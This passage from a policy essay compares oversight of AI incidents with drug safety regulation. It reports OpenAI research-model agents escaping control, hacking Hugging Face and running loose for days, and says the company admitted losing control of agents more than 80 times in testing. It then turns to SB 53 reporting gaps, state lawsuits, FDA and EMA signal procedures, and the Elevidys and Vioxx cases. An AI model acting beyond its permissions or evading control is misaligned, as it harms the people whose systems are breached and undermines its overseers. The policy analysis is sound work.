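A mandatory report would have added little to what OpenAI disclosed voluntarily. It only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. The deadline, counted from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, would have been 4 August, two weeks after the company's public announcement. The report would have been exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of incidents, but with the details anonymised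 and combined.

Arnold and Llerena argue that the law shouldn't make reporting depend on whether an incident involved deception or increased risk, since officials often need a report to find that out. They would instead require a report when the information is likely to change the government's understanding of the danger, for example because it reveals unexpected hacking ability. The July intrusion would clearly qualify under that test, and officials would receive evidence relevant to the model's tier. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident as California, so their laws have the same gap.

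State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong law. By September he was calling its failure to cover the hack a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It wanted the law to require companies to monitor their models during training and testing for signs of serious misconduct, such as hacking or reading private data. It also wanted tighter security rules at every stage of development.

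These changes address failures in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI had not monitored the research model and its agents were loose for days before anyone stopped them. But as Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the request, it would not require a company to revisit a model's rating after an incident or let anyone else do so.

Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring. He accepted that the protections might be necessary. His objection is weaker while SB 53's framework duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would become stronger if the legislature extended the new requirements to smaller developers.

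### What the state attorneys general did

State attorneys general, who enforce consumer law, turned to older statutes. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts, including those of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They said the company might have violated state and federal law, and mentioned consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes without citing a particular provision.

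They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including everything relating to the unreleased model, which would cover any private assessment of its tier. They also demanded protection for whistleblowers. The letter could not force OpenAI to hand anything over, but they warned that if the dispute went to court, OpenAI could face sanctions for failing to preserve the records.

The attorneys general also wanted OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. This was a reasonable response to the July escape. Stopping the tests would have made another intrusion less likely, but it would also have made OpenAI less likely to discover that a model had crossed a threshold, since much of its evidence for rating Astra Critical came from tests of advanced hacking.

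Alabama went further on 24 August, when its attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed more information about the intrusion. It is not clear what the state has received. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) mentions no lawsuit by Alabama as of mid-November. Florida had already sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT in June, before the intrusion.

California acted later but has gone furthest. In September its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the intrusion. He served a subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November.

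The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Yet the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to comply with its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 forbids. One likely reason for the omission is that SB 53 provides only for fines when a developer breaks its own framework, whereas California wants court orders to make OpenAI change how it tests models. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that break other laws.

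According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office during its investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The state says that OpenAI otherwise answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. But OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

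By 5 December the case was less than three weeks old, and the state's allegations were untested. If the case proceeds, California may be able to obtain any private rating of the research model, which would be relevant to the claim that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper oversight. The court could then restrict OpenAI's testing without deciding whether any model had crossed a capability threshold. Such lawsuits may also discourage companies from recording doubts about a rating, since those records could become evidence against them.

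## How a drug safety signal becomes a new label or a withdrawal

California can sue OpenAI over an incident, but no state official can change the risk tier of an OpenAI model. Drug regulators have the equivalent power. A regulator approves a medicine when it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, and it can reopen that judgement for as long as the drug is on sale, even if the manufacturer disagrees. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this in the United States, while the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the national regulators and the European Commission share the job in the European Union.

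### From individual reports to a signal

Most signals begin with reports of adverse events in single patients. An adverse event is any medical harm that follows the use of a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. American doctors and patients may report an event to the FDA or to the manufacturer. A manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected event must tell the FDA within 15 days. European companies must report serious suspected reactions within 15 days and other suspected reactions within 90.

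The reports go into large databases. The FDA moved its data from FAERS to a new system, AEMS, on 11 March 2026, according to FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. For most novel drugs, reviewers should screen new reports every week for the first three years after approval, according to FDA (2024) guidance. After that, they should check each week only for events they already have reason to watch, and run a statistical search of all the drug's reports at least once a year.

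Reviewers also find signals in clinical trials, medical journals, foreign regulators' reports, congressional inquiries and the press. Anyone may file a citizen petition, a formal request that the FDA must answer but can deny. Outsiders can therefore give the agency evidence without the manufacturer's help, although FDA staff decide whether it is a signal.

### Disproportionality analysis

The statistical search looks for events that turn up unusually often in the reports about one drug. Suppose a database holds 200,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern an invented drug X:

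| | Liver failure | All other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,990 | 197,010 | 199,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 3% of the reports about drug X (30 ÷ 1,000) and 1% of the reports about other drugs (1,990 ÷ 199,000). Dividing the first share by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 3. Some analysts prefer the reporting odds ratio, which compares 30 ÷ 970 with 1,990 ÷ 197,010 and is about 3.06 here (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 4.4). Drug X would easily meet one common rule for flagging a drug and an event, which requires a proportional ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and a standard statistical test result suggesting that the excess is not due to chance.

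The ratio doesn't mean that drug X triples the risk of liver failure. The table has no column for people who took the drug and stayed well, so 30 cases among ten thousand users produce the same ratio as 30 cases among ten million. News coverage can also inflate the ratio. If 20 of the 30 reports came in only because doctors had read about the problem, removing them would leave 10 ÷ 980 against 1%, a ratio of about 1. The ratio could also be high because doctors give drug X mainly to people whose livers are already failing. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* also lists duplicate reports and the effects of other medicines as distortions.

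The method can also miss real dangers. Suppose drug X also causes headaches, and patients send in 2,000 more reports about them. The 30 cases of liver failure are now only 1% of the drug's reports, so the excess disappears even though the risk of liver failure is the same. For reasons like these, the FDA treats the results as hypotheses and warns its reviewers that a normal ratio does not invalidate a signal found in another way.

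### Triage and evaluation at the FDA

The FDA's *Collaborative Identification, Evaluation, and Resolution of a Newly Identified Safety Signal (NISS)* (2020) sets out what happens next in the agency's drug centre. Any staff member may open a file on a signal that meets the criteria. If the centre has already closed a file on the same problem, whoever finds the new evidence reopens it. None of the AI companies' frameworks has such a simple rule.

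Triage comes first and should generally take no more than 45 days. One employee can do it with rough counts of reports, an estimate of how many people use the drug and a quick literature check. If the signal needs more work, a team from several disciplines evaluates it. The team has six months if the risk could harm public health or upset the drug's balance of benefit and risk, and 12 months if it seems less important. The official in charge can add up to six months while waiting for data from the manufacturer, advice from a committee or the results of an inspection. The centre's leadership sets a faster timetable when patients have died, many more may be at risk and quick action could save lives.

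To judge whether a drug caused a harm, reviewers ask whether the harm followed the drug at a plausible interval, whether it stopped when the patient stopped the drug, whether it returned when the patient started again, and whether another illness or medicine explains it better. A single well-documented case can be enough, particularly if the event is rare and usually caused by drugs. Reviewers then class the risk as identified, indeterminate or refuted. The FDA can still act on an indeterminate risk, for instance by changing the label or requiring a study.

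The public hears about some signals before the FDA has finished evaluating them. The law requires the agency to post a quarterly list of potential serious risks found in its database of reports. The agency stresses that listing a drug does not mean it has concluded that the drug caused the harm. It should normally tell the manufacturer about a signal within a month of when the evaluation team's leader is appointed.

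The evaluation deadlines are internal targets, and if the FDA misses one, that is not grounds for fining a company or suspending a drug. The agency seems to meet most of them. Eastern Research Group's *Assessment of Systems and Processes to Support Evaluation of Postmarket Safety Signals* (2022), which the FDA commissioned, examined the files opened in the procedure's first year. Most met the 45-day target, and most evaluations finished within their six or 12 months. But timing starts only when an employee decides that there is a signal, and some staff delayed opening a file to get more time for preliminary work. The recorded times therefore understate the real ones, and nobody outside the agency can see how long an employee looked at a signal before opening a file.

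### From a finding to a new label

US rules call for a warning once there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association" between a drug and a serious hazard, even if causation has not been proven. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* points out that "reasonable evidence" is open to interpretation, so the drug regulator's threshold is hardly more exact than OpenAI's definition of Critical. However, the drug's manufacturer does not have the last word on what the threshold means. In practice, according to the Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy's *A Framework for Evaluating the Impact of Prescription Drug Postmarketing Safety Labeling* (2019), the FDA considers how serious the harm is relative to the benefits of treatment, how large the risk is, how strong the evidence of causation is, how many people use the drug and what alternatives they have.

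Until 2007, the FDA could only ask a company to change a drug's label. Companies usually agreed, but often after long negotiations. The agency's main threat was to begin withdrawing the drug, which would also have taken it away from patients it was helping. After the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) had left the market, Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes.

According to the FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes Under Section 505(o)(4) of the FD&C Act* (2019), the agency first tells the company in a letter what it has learned and what the label should include. The company has 30 days to submit a revised label or a rebuttal. If the two sides disagree, they have another 30 days to talk, which the FDA can extend, generally by no more than 30 more. If they still disagree, the FDA issues an order within 15 days, as its *Safety Labeling Change Orders* explains, and posts it on its website.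 A company that doesn't reply to the first letter loses its chance to negotiate and may receive an order immediately.

Along with required changes, which a company can only dispute, the same letter can contain changes that the FDA requests and the company can decline. Staff have to list the requested changes separately because the deadlines do not apply to them.

The targets for a risk on the six-month track add up to roughly ten months from the opening of the file to an order, or about 17 months with both extensions. A company that agrees with the regulator's reading of the evidence can shorten this considerably by changing its label at once.

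Label changes are common. Of the 278 new drugs that the FDA approved between October 2002 and the end of 2014, 70% later had at least one safety-related update, the Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy reports, though only about 9% of label changes involve a boxed warning. A warning based on incomplete evidence can be wrong and do harm. In 2009 the FDA put a boxed warning about changes in behaviour and suicidal thoughts on varenicline (Chantix), which helps people stop smoking. Prescriptions fell considerably while the use of nicotine replacement stayed the same, which suggests that some smokers went without treatment. A large trial later found no significant increase in these effects, and the FDA removed the warning in 2016, seven years after adding it.

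### Powers to withdraw a drug in the United States

The FDA may withdraw its approval of a drug if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe, or that it can no longer be considered safe when used as the label directs. The agency must first offer the company a hearing, and a company that requests one can keep selling the drug in the meantime. In October 2020, the FDA proposed withdrawing approval of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, after a follow-up trial failed to show a benefit. It made its final decision in April 2023. That case concerned effectiveness rather than safety, but the right to a hearing is similar.

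If a drug poses an imminent hazard, the US health secretary can suspend its approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. The only well-known use of this power was in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin. The FDA has somewhat stronger powers over biological products, such as vaccines and gene therapies. It can suspend a licence when it finds a danger to health, and it can order a recall, which it can't do for most ordinary drugs.

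The formal route is slow and the emergency route is extreme, so most drugs that leave the American market for safety reasons do so because the company agrees to withdraw them. Companies would agree less often if the regulator had no legal power to force a withdrawal, since a company that expects to lose a hearing has good reason to withdraw its drug first.

### The European timetable

The European path has similar stages under different names. EMA, national regulators and companies search a shared database, EudraVigilance. Whoever finds a possible signal checks whether the evidence justifies further analysis, a step called validation. If it does, the signal goes into EMA's tracking system, and the country responsible for monitoring that drug has 30 days to confirm it. A company that discovers a problem needing immediate attention must notify the authorities within three working days.

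Confirmed signals go to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), which meets every month. Each member state appoints a member, and the Commission appoints independent experts and representatives of patients and health professionals. PRAC ranks the signals, appoints a country to lead each assessment and may demand more data from the company, which usually has about two months to reply. EU law requires a timescale for the assessment that suits the extent and seriousness of the problem, but sets no fixed deadline. If PRAC recommends a new label, it usually asks the company to apply for the change within two months. Europe therefore has a firmer deadline than the United States for confirming a signal but a looser one for assessing it.

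A separate urgent procedure covers the most serious cases. A member state or the Commission must start it when safety data lead them to consider suspending or revoking a drug's authorisation or banning its supply, and the drug is on sale in more than one country. PRAC has 60 days after the evidence is submitted to make a recommendation. If any of the drugs under review has an EU-wide authorisation, EMA's main medicines committee, the CHMP, has 30 days to give its opinion, and the Commission then takes a binding decision. If only national authorities approved the drugs, a group representing those authorities has 30 days to agree a position.

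A member state can suspend a drug on its own territory immediately, without waiting for this process to finish, if public health requires it. It must inform the other member states by the next working day. Each of the 27 governments can also force a review of the drug for the whole Union. The legal test also favours action, because national authorities must suspend, revoke or change an authorisation if they conclude that a drug is harmful or that its benefits no longer outweigh its risks.

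### Who signs the decision and who pays for it

Neither system completely separates safety review from approval. The FDA has an Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, which looks for harm in drugs already on sale. But when a signal concerns an ordinary approved drug, a director or deputy in the Office of New Drugs, the office that approves drugs, signs the decision. The surveillance office must have a member on the team whenever the evidence includes its database reports or population studies. That member cannot sign the decision, but can object to it and take the objection as far as a special panel and the head of the drug centre.

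The argument for this arrangement is that a drug's risks have to be weighed against its benefits, and the people who approved it know the benefits best. A specialist in side effects might warn against a toxic cancer drug that is the only one that works. The objection is that a new warning can look like an admission that the approval was wrong, and the officials who approved the drug are poorly placed to admit that. Europe separates safety review from approval more, by making PRAC a standing committee of its own. But for drugs authorised across the EU, PRAC makes its recommendation to the CHMP, the committee that backed the drug's approval. The CHMP must explain in writing any departure from PRAC's advice.

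Companies pay for much of this work in both the US and Europe. Industry fees cover about two thirds of the FDA's programme for human drugs and about nine tenths of EMA's budget. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA charged $4.3 million for a drug application with clinical data. The FDA renegotiates its fee programme with industry every five years and makes performance commitments in return, most of which have been about how fast it reviews new drugs. The original 1992 law did not allow the FDA to spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval. Congress loosened that rule in 2002 and again in 2007, and the agreement for 2018 to 2022 included a commitment to evaluate safety findings promptly, which led to the assessment by Eastern Research Group.

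A regulator funded by fees has a nontrivial conflict of interest, but a milder one than a company rating its own product. It has some reason to keep the companies that pay it content, and deadlines that apply to approvals but not to safety work could lead staff to prioritize approvals. But a company owes the fee whatever the FDA decides, and it can't take its application to a competing US regulator.

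### How often signals lead to action, and on what evidence

*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), by Dhodapkar and colleagues, tracked all 603 potential signals that the FDA had drawn from its database and posted between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021, the agency had resolved 413 of them (68.5%). Among signals at least three years old, it had resolved 93.2%. The resolved signals led to regulatory action in 322 cases, nearly always a label change, and to no action in the other 91.

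The FDA's action rate of 78% is probably high because weak signals had dropped out before they reached the public list, not because the agency approves nearly every warning its staff propose. Eastern Research Group found that the drug centre closed most of its files at triage.

The researchers then checked the FDA's conclusions against published research for a smaller group of 82 signals from 2014 and 2015. The agency had resolved 76 of these, and 57 of the 76 had relevant published studies. At least one study supported the FDA's action for only 17 of the 57. Public assessments from Sentinel, the FDA's system for searching insurance claims and health records, covered four of the signals and supported none of the agency's actions.

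The FDA may be acting on weak evidence, or it may have better evidence than it publishes, since it can read company data and the full text of patient reports, which outsiders cannot. The study can't show which explanation is right. The lack of a supporting study also isn't evidence against a reaction, because the reaction may be too rare for any feasible study to detect.

Other work confirms that regulators rely heavily on individual cases. A review cited in *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* found that about two thirds of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009, including boxed warnings and withdrawals, rested on spontaneous case reports. Pooled analyses of trials prompted some others, including the heart warning on the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia). *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence* describes a review of more than 2,400 signals from 1986 to 2019,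 only 2.9% of which were based on population data. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that the evidence for 72% of the withdrawals it studied was anecdotal reports.

Who starts the process also matters. For 22 new drugs approved in 2008, the FDA initiated nine of the ten later changes to boxed warnings, but only 43 of 134 changes to the ordinary list of side effects. Manufacturers' safety databases were the most frequent trigger overall. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the pattern is what one would expect if companies readily report minor problems and leave the regulator to raise those that would hurt sales.

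### How long action takes

Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), tested whether the 2007 reform had made the FDA act faster on safety problems. For all 560 novel drugs approved from 2001 to 2019, they measured the time from approval to the first serious safety action, defined as a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new or strengthened boxed warning, or a public safety communication. They followed the drugs to the end of 2024, by which time the FDA had taken such action on 130 of them.

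Within five years of approval, the FDA had acted on 20.7% of the drugs approved before the reform took effect and 14.4% of those approved afterwards. The difference could easily be chance, and after adjusting for the types of drug, the researchers found no statistically significant change in the time to a first action. Among drugs that did face action within five years, the median wait fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. This drop is encouraging but easy to misread, because the medians leave out every drug on which the FDA took longer or never acted. A shorter wait could reflect the new powers, better data or a different mix of drugs.

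The time from approval to action is also a poor measure of how quickly a regulator responds. If a side effect takes four years to appear, that time will be long even if the FDA acts the next day. A regulator's response time has to start from the first sign of harm.

The time from a medicine's launch to its withdrawal has fallen steeply, judging by figures in *Drug safety*, a commentary on withdrawn medicines. The median was 37 years for withdrawn medicines launched before 1961, 17 years for those launched from 1961 to 1975, six years for those from 1976 to 1990, and three years for those from 1991 to 2013. In the last group, the median time from launch to the first report of the adverse reaction was about one year, and the median time from that report to withdrawal was about another year.

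Much of this improvement appears only because the data leave out slow withdrawals of recent drugs, which have not happened yet. A medicine launched in 2008 was included only if it left the market within about five years, whereas one launched in 1950 had six decades. Regulators may well have become faster, but by less than these medians suggest.

*Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* covers 95 products withdrawn between 1957 and 2011 after reported deaths. The longest interval from a first reported death to a withdrawal was 56 years, for phenobarbital, a sedative and epilepsy drug that Sweden withdrew in 1985. Only 26 of the 95 products were reportedly withdrawn in every country where they were sold, and 16 stayed on sale somewhere after at least two countries had withdrawn them. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since a poor country may have no better alternative.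 But several regulators could look at the same deaths and reach different decisions, so an outside authority doesn't guarantee a single right answer.

### Elevidys, March to November 2025

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the muscles of boys and young men. It is made by Sarepta Therapeutics, an American company, and given as a single infusion of a modified virus that carries a replacement gene into the patient's cells. The FDA first approved Elevidys in June 2023 for children aged four and five who could still walk, and a year later extended the approval to patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk. Peter Marks, who then ran the FDA's biologics centre, overruled reviewers who thought the evidence of benefit was too weak.

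| Date in 2025 | What happened | Legal character |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Sarepta disclosed that a patient had died of acute liver failure | Company announcement |
| 15 June | Sarepta disclosed a second such death and stopped shipments for patients who could not walk | Voluntary |
| 24 June | The FDA announced that it was investigating | Investigation |
| 18 July | The FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments, and Sarepta refused | Request |
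| 18 July | The FDA announced a halt to Sarepta's trials of related therapies | Binding clinical hold |
| 21 July | Sarepta agreed to pause all US shipments by the end of the next day | Voluntary |
| 28 July | The FDA recommended lifting the pause for patients who could walk, and shipments to them resumed | Recommendation |
| 14 November | The FDA approved a boxed warning and restricted the drug to patients who can walk | Binding label |

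Both Elevidys patients whose deaths Sarepta disclosed in March and June were teenagers who could not walk. The FDA made its request in July, after news that a third patient, a man in a trial of a different Sarepta therapy, had died. That therapy used the same type of virus, which made a common cause more plausible, but the man had not received Elevidys. Sarepta replied that its data showed no new danger for patients who could walk, and that it would keep supplying them.

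Sarepta was free to refuse, because the FDA's request was not binding and the agency had not suspended the licence. The clinical hold on the related trials, by contrast, took effect the same day without Sarepta's consent. After three days the company gave way on the shipments, saying it wanted to answer the FDA's questions and keep a good working relationship with the agency. A company whose future products all need FDA approval can't ignore the agency's wishes for long, and Sarepta also knew that an order might follow.

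Asking first let the FDA act within a day of the news without having to defend a formal finding of danger, and reverse course just as easily. It did so ten days later, after looking into the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil who had received Elevidys and concluding that the treatment was probably not to blame. Asking first also meant that for several days Sarepta decided who could still receive a drug that the FDA wanted stopped. A few days may matter more with a single, irreversible infusion than with a daily pill.

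Sarepta's position had some merit, since the FDA's final decision in November let the company keep supplying the patients it had wanted to supply. The drug's label now carries a boxed warning about acute liver injury and liver failure, and Sarepta has to run another safety study. The FDA removed the approved use for patients who could not walk.

The new Elevidys label came 241 days after the first death was disclosed and 143 days after the FDA announced its investigation. Most of the protection came earlier, in June, when Sarepta chose to stop providing the drug to patients who could not walk, the group in which both deaths from it had occurred. Sarepta did this before the FDA had publicly said it was investigating.

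On 22 August 2025, a month after its dispute with Sarepta, the same FDA centre suspended the US licence of Ixchiq, a vaccine against the chikungunya virus, because of serious side effects. The manufacturer, Valneva, disagreed with the order but had to stop selling the vaccine in the United States immediately.

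## Rofecoxib (Vioxx), 1999 to 2004

The FDA gained the power to order label changes largely because of rofecoxib, a painkiller that the American company Merck sold as Vioxx. A trial linked the drug to heart attacks in March 2000, but the agency could only negotiate with Merck over how the label should describe the risk, and the new label did not appear until April 2002. Merck kept selling the drug until September 2004, when a second trial gave clearer evidence of the risk.

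### Approval and the VIGOR trial

Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 contributes to pain and inflammation, while COX-1 helps protect the stomach and makes blood platelets clump. Rofecoxib blocks COX-2 and has little effect on COX-1, so Merck hoped it would cause fewer ulcers. But COX-2 also helps the body make prostacyclin, which helps prevent clots, so a drug that blocks only COX-2 might make heart attacks more likely.

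The FDA approved rofecoxib in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. Sandra Kweder, a deputy director of the FDA office that approves new drugs, gave the agency's account in *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D* (2004). She wrote that the original trials covered about 5,000 patients and showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes. An FDA reviewer had still recorded a "theoretical concern" about clots and wanted a larger database, but the label did not mention the concern. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, David Graham of the FDA's Office of Drug Safety cited a pre-approval Merck study that found nearly seven times the risk of heart attack at a low dose.

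Merck designed its next large trial, VIGOR, to show that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues) reported the results in November 2000. The trial randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to a standard dose of naproxen or to 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. Over a median of nine months, patients on rofecoxib had fewer than half as many ulcers, bleeds and similar events (2.1 per 100 patient-years against 4.5). However, 0.4% of them had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. The death rate from heart disease and strokes was 0.2% in both groups.

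The trial could not show which drug caused the difference in heart attacks. It had no placebo group, because patients with rheumatoid arthritis could not be expected to go without pain relief for months. It also excluded people who took aspirin, which can cause stomach bleeding but helps prevent heart attacks.

### Merck's naproxen explanation

Merck concluded that naproxen had prevented heart attacks and that rofecoxib had not caused them. Its chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, defended this view at a hearing in November 2004, recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005). He said that naproxen taken twice a day acts on platelets much as aspirin does. Merck had also found no difference in heart problems in two trials that compared rofecoxib with a placebo in patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. The VIGOR researchers had anticipated that older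 painkillers might protect the heart, so Merck's explanation was not simply an afterthought.

The size of the difference was a serious problem for Merck's explanation. If naproxen alone was responsible, it would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks. Gurkipal Singh, a Stanford researcher, told the senators that aspirin prevents only about 20% to 35%. He did not think naproxen could do better, because it disables platelets only temporarily, while aspirin does so permanently.

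On the other hand, VIGOR recorded so few heart attacks that chance could have exaggerated the difference. The published paper also left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group. *Expression of Concern* (2005), by Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, editors of the same journal, gave the figures with and without the missing cases. The last column below converts the editors' ratios into the share of heart attacks that naproxen must have prevented if rofecoxib did no harm.

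| | Heart attacks, rofecoxib and naproxen | Ratio of rates (95% confidence interval) | Share naproxen must have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the three cases | 17 and 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) | 76% (28% to 94%) |
| With the three cases | 20 and 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) | 80% (40% to 95%) |

The data without the missing cases were just compatible with rofecoxib being harmless and naproxen preventing heart attacks about as well as aspirin. Once those cases were included, naproxen would have had to work better than aspirin for rofecoxib to be harmless. Even the full data could not exclude a mixture, in which naproxen prevented some heart attacks, rofecoxib caused others and chance widened the gap. So in 2000 Merck could reasonably say that naproxen might explain part of the gap, but it had weak grounds for saying that naproxen explained all of it.

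A memorandum disclosed in later lawsuits showed that at least two of the paper's authors knew about the three heart attacks by 5 July 2000, more than four months before publication. Curfman and colleagues also found that someone had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before its first submission. The three cases may have fallen after a cut-off date, because the figures without them run only to 10 February 2000. That might justify leaving them out of the main count, but the authors had time to mention them. The FDA made the fuller data public in 2001, so the omission misled the journal's readers more than it misled the regulator.

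### The trial that could have settled it sooner

The most direct test would have compared 50 mg of rofecoxib with a placebo, and preferably with naproxen too, in a trial large enough to count heart attacks. Researchers could not give arthritis patients a placebo for long, but they could recruit people who did not need a painkiller. Merck was already doing so in APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib prevents bowel polyps. The original design included a 50 mg group, but the organisers dropped it after assigning 26 patients to it.

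VIGOR enrolled its patients in about six months. If Merck had started an equally large placebo trial in early 2001 and recruited as quickly, it could have had two years of data on everyone by the autumn of 2003, a year before rofecoxib left the market. Testing the 50 mg dose might have produced an answer much sooner, since Singh testified that the difference in VIGOR began to appear after about six weeks. Some doctors would have objected to giving volunteers a suspect dose, although other patients were already taking it on prescription.

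The FDA had no power to order such a trial. Kweder told the Senate Finance Committee that there were "not very many options" for testing heart risk, and that the trials already under way would be informative. Merck planned to combine the heart data from three large placebo-controlled trials, including APPROVe. This was a sensible use of existing trials, but it made the timing of the answer depend on studies that Merck had designed for other purposes.

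### Fourteen months of negotiation over the label

Merck gave the VIGOR results to the FDA in June 2000. In February 2001 the agency took them to its committee of outside arthritis experts, joined by two heart specialists. The committee advised the FDA to make sure the trials under way could measure heart risk. According to KFF Health News' *FDA Asks Congress for More Authority Over Prescription Drug Warning Labels*, talks with Merck about a new label lasted from that month until April 2002.

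Kweder explained the delay at a second hearing, recorded in *FDA's Drug Approval Process* (Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, 2005). "We have to negotiate with the company," she said, about both the wording and its place on the label. Merck rejected many of the FDA's proposals, and the FDA rejected most of Merck's. These talks normally took several months at most.

Merck had good reason to resist a strong warning. Rofecoxib's sales reached $2.5 billion in 2003, and a warning about heart attacks might have led doctors to prescribe something else. But Gilmartin attributed the delay to the FDA's requests for more data, and Kweder agreed that both sides had been gathering evidence. She told the Senate Finance Committee that Merck had acted responsibly throughout. Waiting for more evidence hardly justified leaving patients without a warning, since it could have been revised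 as the evidence came in. Kweder later said that a public web page on emerging risks, which the government was then proposing, would have alerted people well before the label changed.

The label of 11 April 2002, which Merck and the FDA had negotiated for 14 months, described the heart attacks in VIGOR, advised against long-term use of the 50 mg dose, and included the reassuring results from an Alzheimer's trial. The new heart risk information appeared under "Precautions" instead of the more prominent "Warnings". Kweder said the distinction was of little practical help and that the FDA was about to merge the two sections. Graham testified that the change had "absolutely no effect" on how often doctors prescribed the high dose, which would mean that it did little to protect the patients at greatest risk.

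### APPROVe and its safety board

*Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported the evidence that ended the dispute. The APPROVe trial enrolled 2,586 people who had previously had bowel polyps. Half took 25 mg of rofecoxib a day, an ordinary dose, and half took a placebo, for a planned three years. Outside doctors decided whether each suspected heart attack, stroke or other clotting event was real, without knowing which treatment the patient had received.

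They confirmed such events in 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years. The ratio of the two rates was 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11), and the difference was roughly one extra case per 140 patient-years of treatment. There were 21 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group and 9 in the placebo group. Ten people died in each group. Naproxen could not explain the difference, because nobody in the placebo group was assigned to take it.

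The numbers were almost equal for the first 18 months (22 and 20) and then diverged (24 and 6). Merck stressed this pattern, but it does not show that the drug was safe for the first 18 months. The researchers chose the dividing point after seeing the data, and heart failure was already more common in the rofecoxib group after about five months.

A trial's safety board is a group of experts who can see the results for each treatment while the trial is running. Patients and their doctors do not know who is taking which treatment, and in APPROVe neither did the Merck staff who monitored the study, apart from one statistician. This secrecy keeps expectations from influencing the results, but it also meant that Merck's executives could not act on the growing difference between the treatments until the board told them.

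Many trials have a stopping rule, which sets in advance how large a difference between groups would justify ending the trial early. The rule has to be strict because a board looks at the data several times, and each look is another chance for a random difference to seem meaningful. With five looks at the usual 5% standard, the risk of at least one false alarm is about 14%. But a strict rule can delay a warning. Graham told the Senate Finance Committee that a trial of the asthma drug salmeterol (Serevent) had found more serious complications with about 97% certainty, which was not enough under the rules for an early look.

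APPROVe had no formal stopping rule, so the board had to use its judgement. One of its four voting members, Marvin Konstam, had received consulting fees from Merck and was first author on a pooled analysis that found no significant extra risk compared with placebo. Even so, the board and the steering committee recommended stopping the trial about two months early.

The board called Merck on the evening of 23 September 2004 and sent the data the next morning. Merck contacted the FDA on 27 September and met its officials the next day. On 30 September Merck announced that it was withdrawing the drug, though the FDA had not ordered it to. Gilmartin said that Merck could have kept selling the drug with a new label, but that other treatments were available.

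Kweder gave the FDA too much credit when she attributed the discovery to its "vigilance in requiring these long-term outcome trials". APPROVe began enrolling patients in February 2000, a month before Merck learned the results of VIGOR, and Kweder later testified that the FDA could not require a company to run a particular trial. The agency did press Merck to monitor heart problems carefully in the trials it was running.

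### David Graham and the Office of Drug Safety

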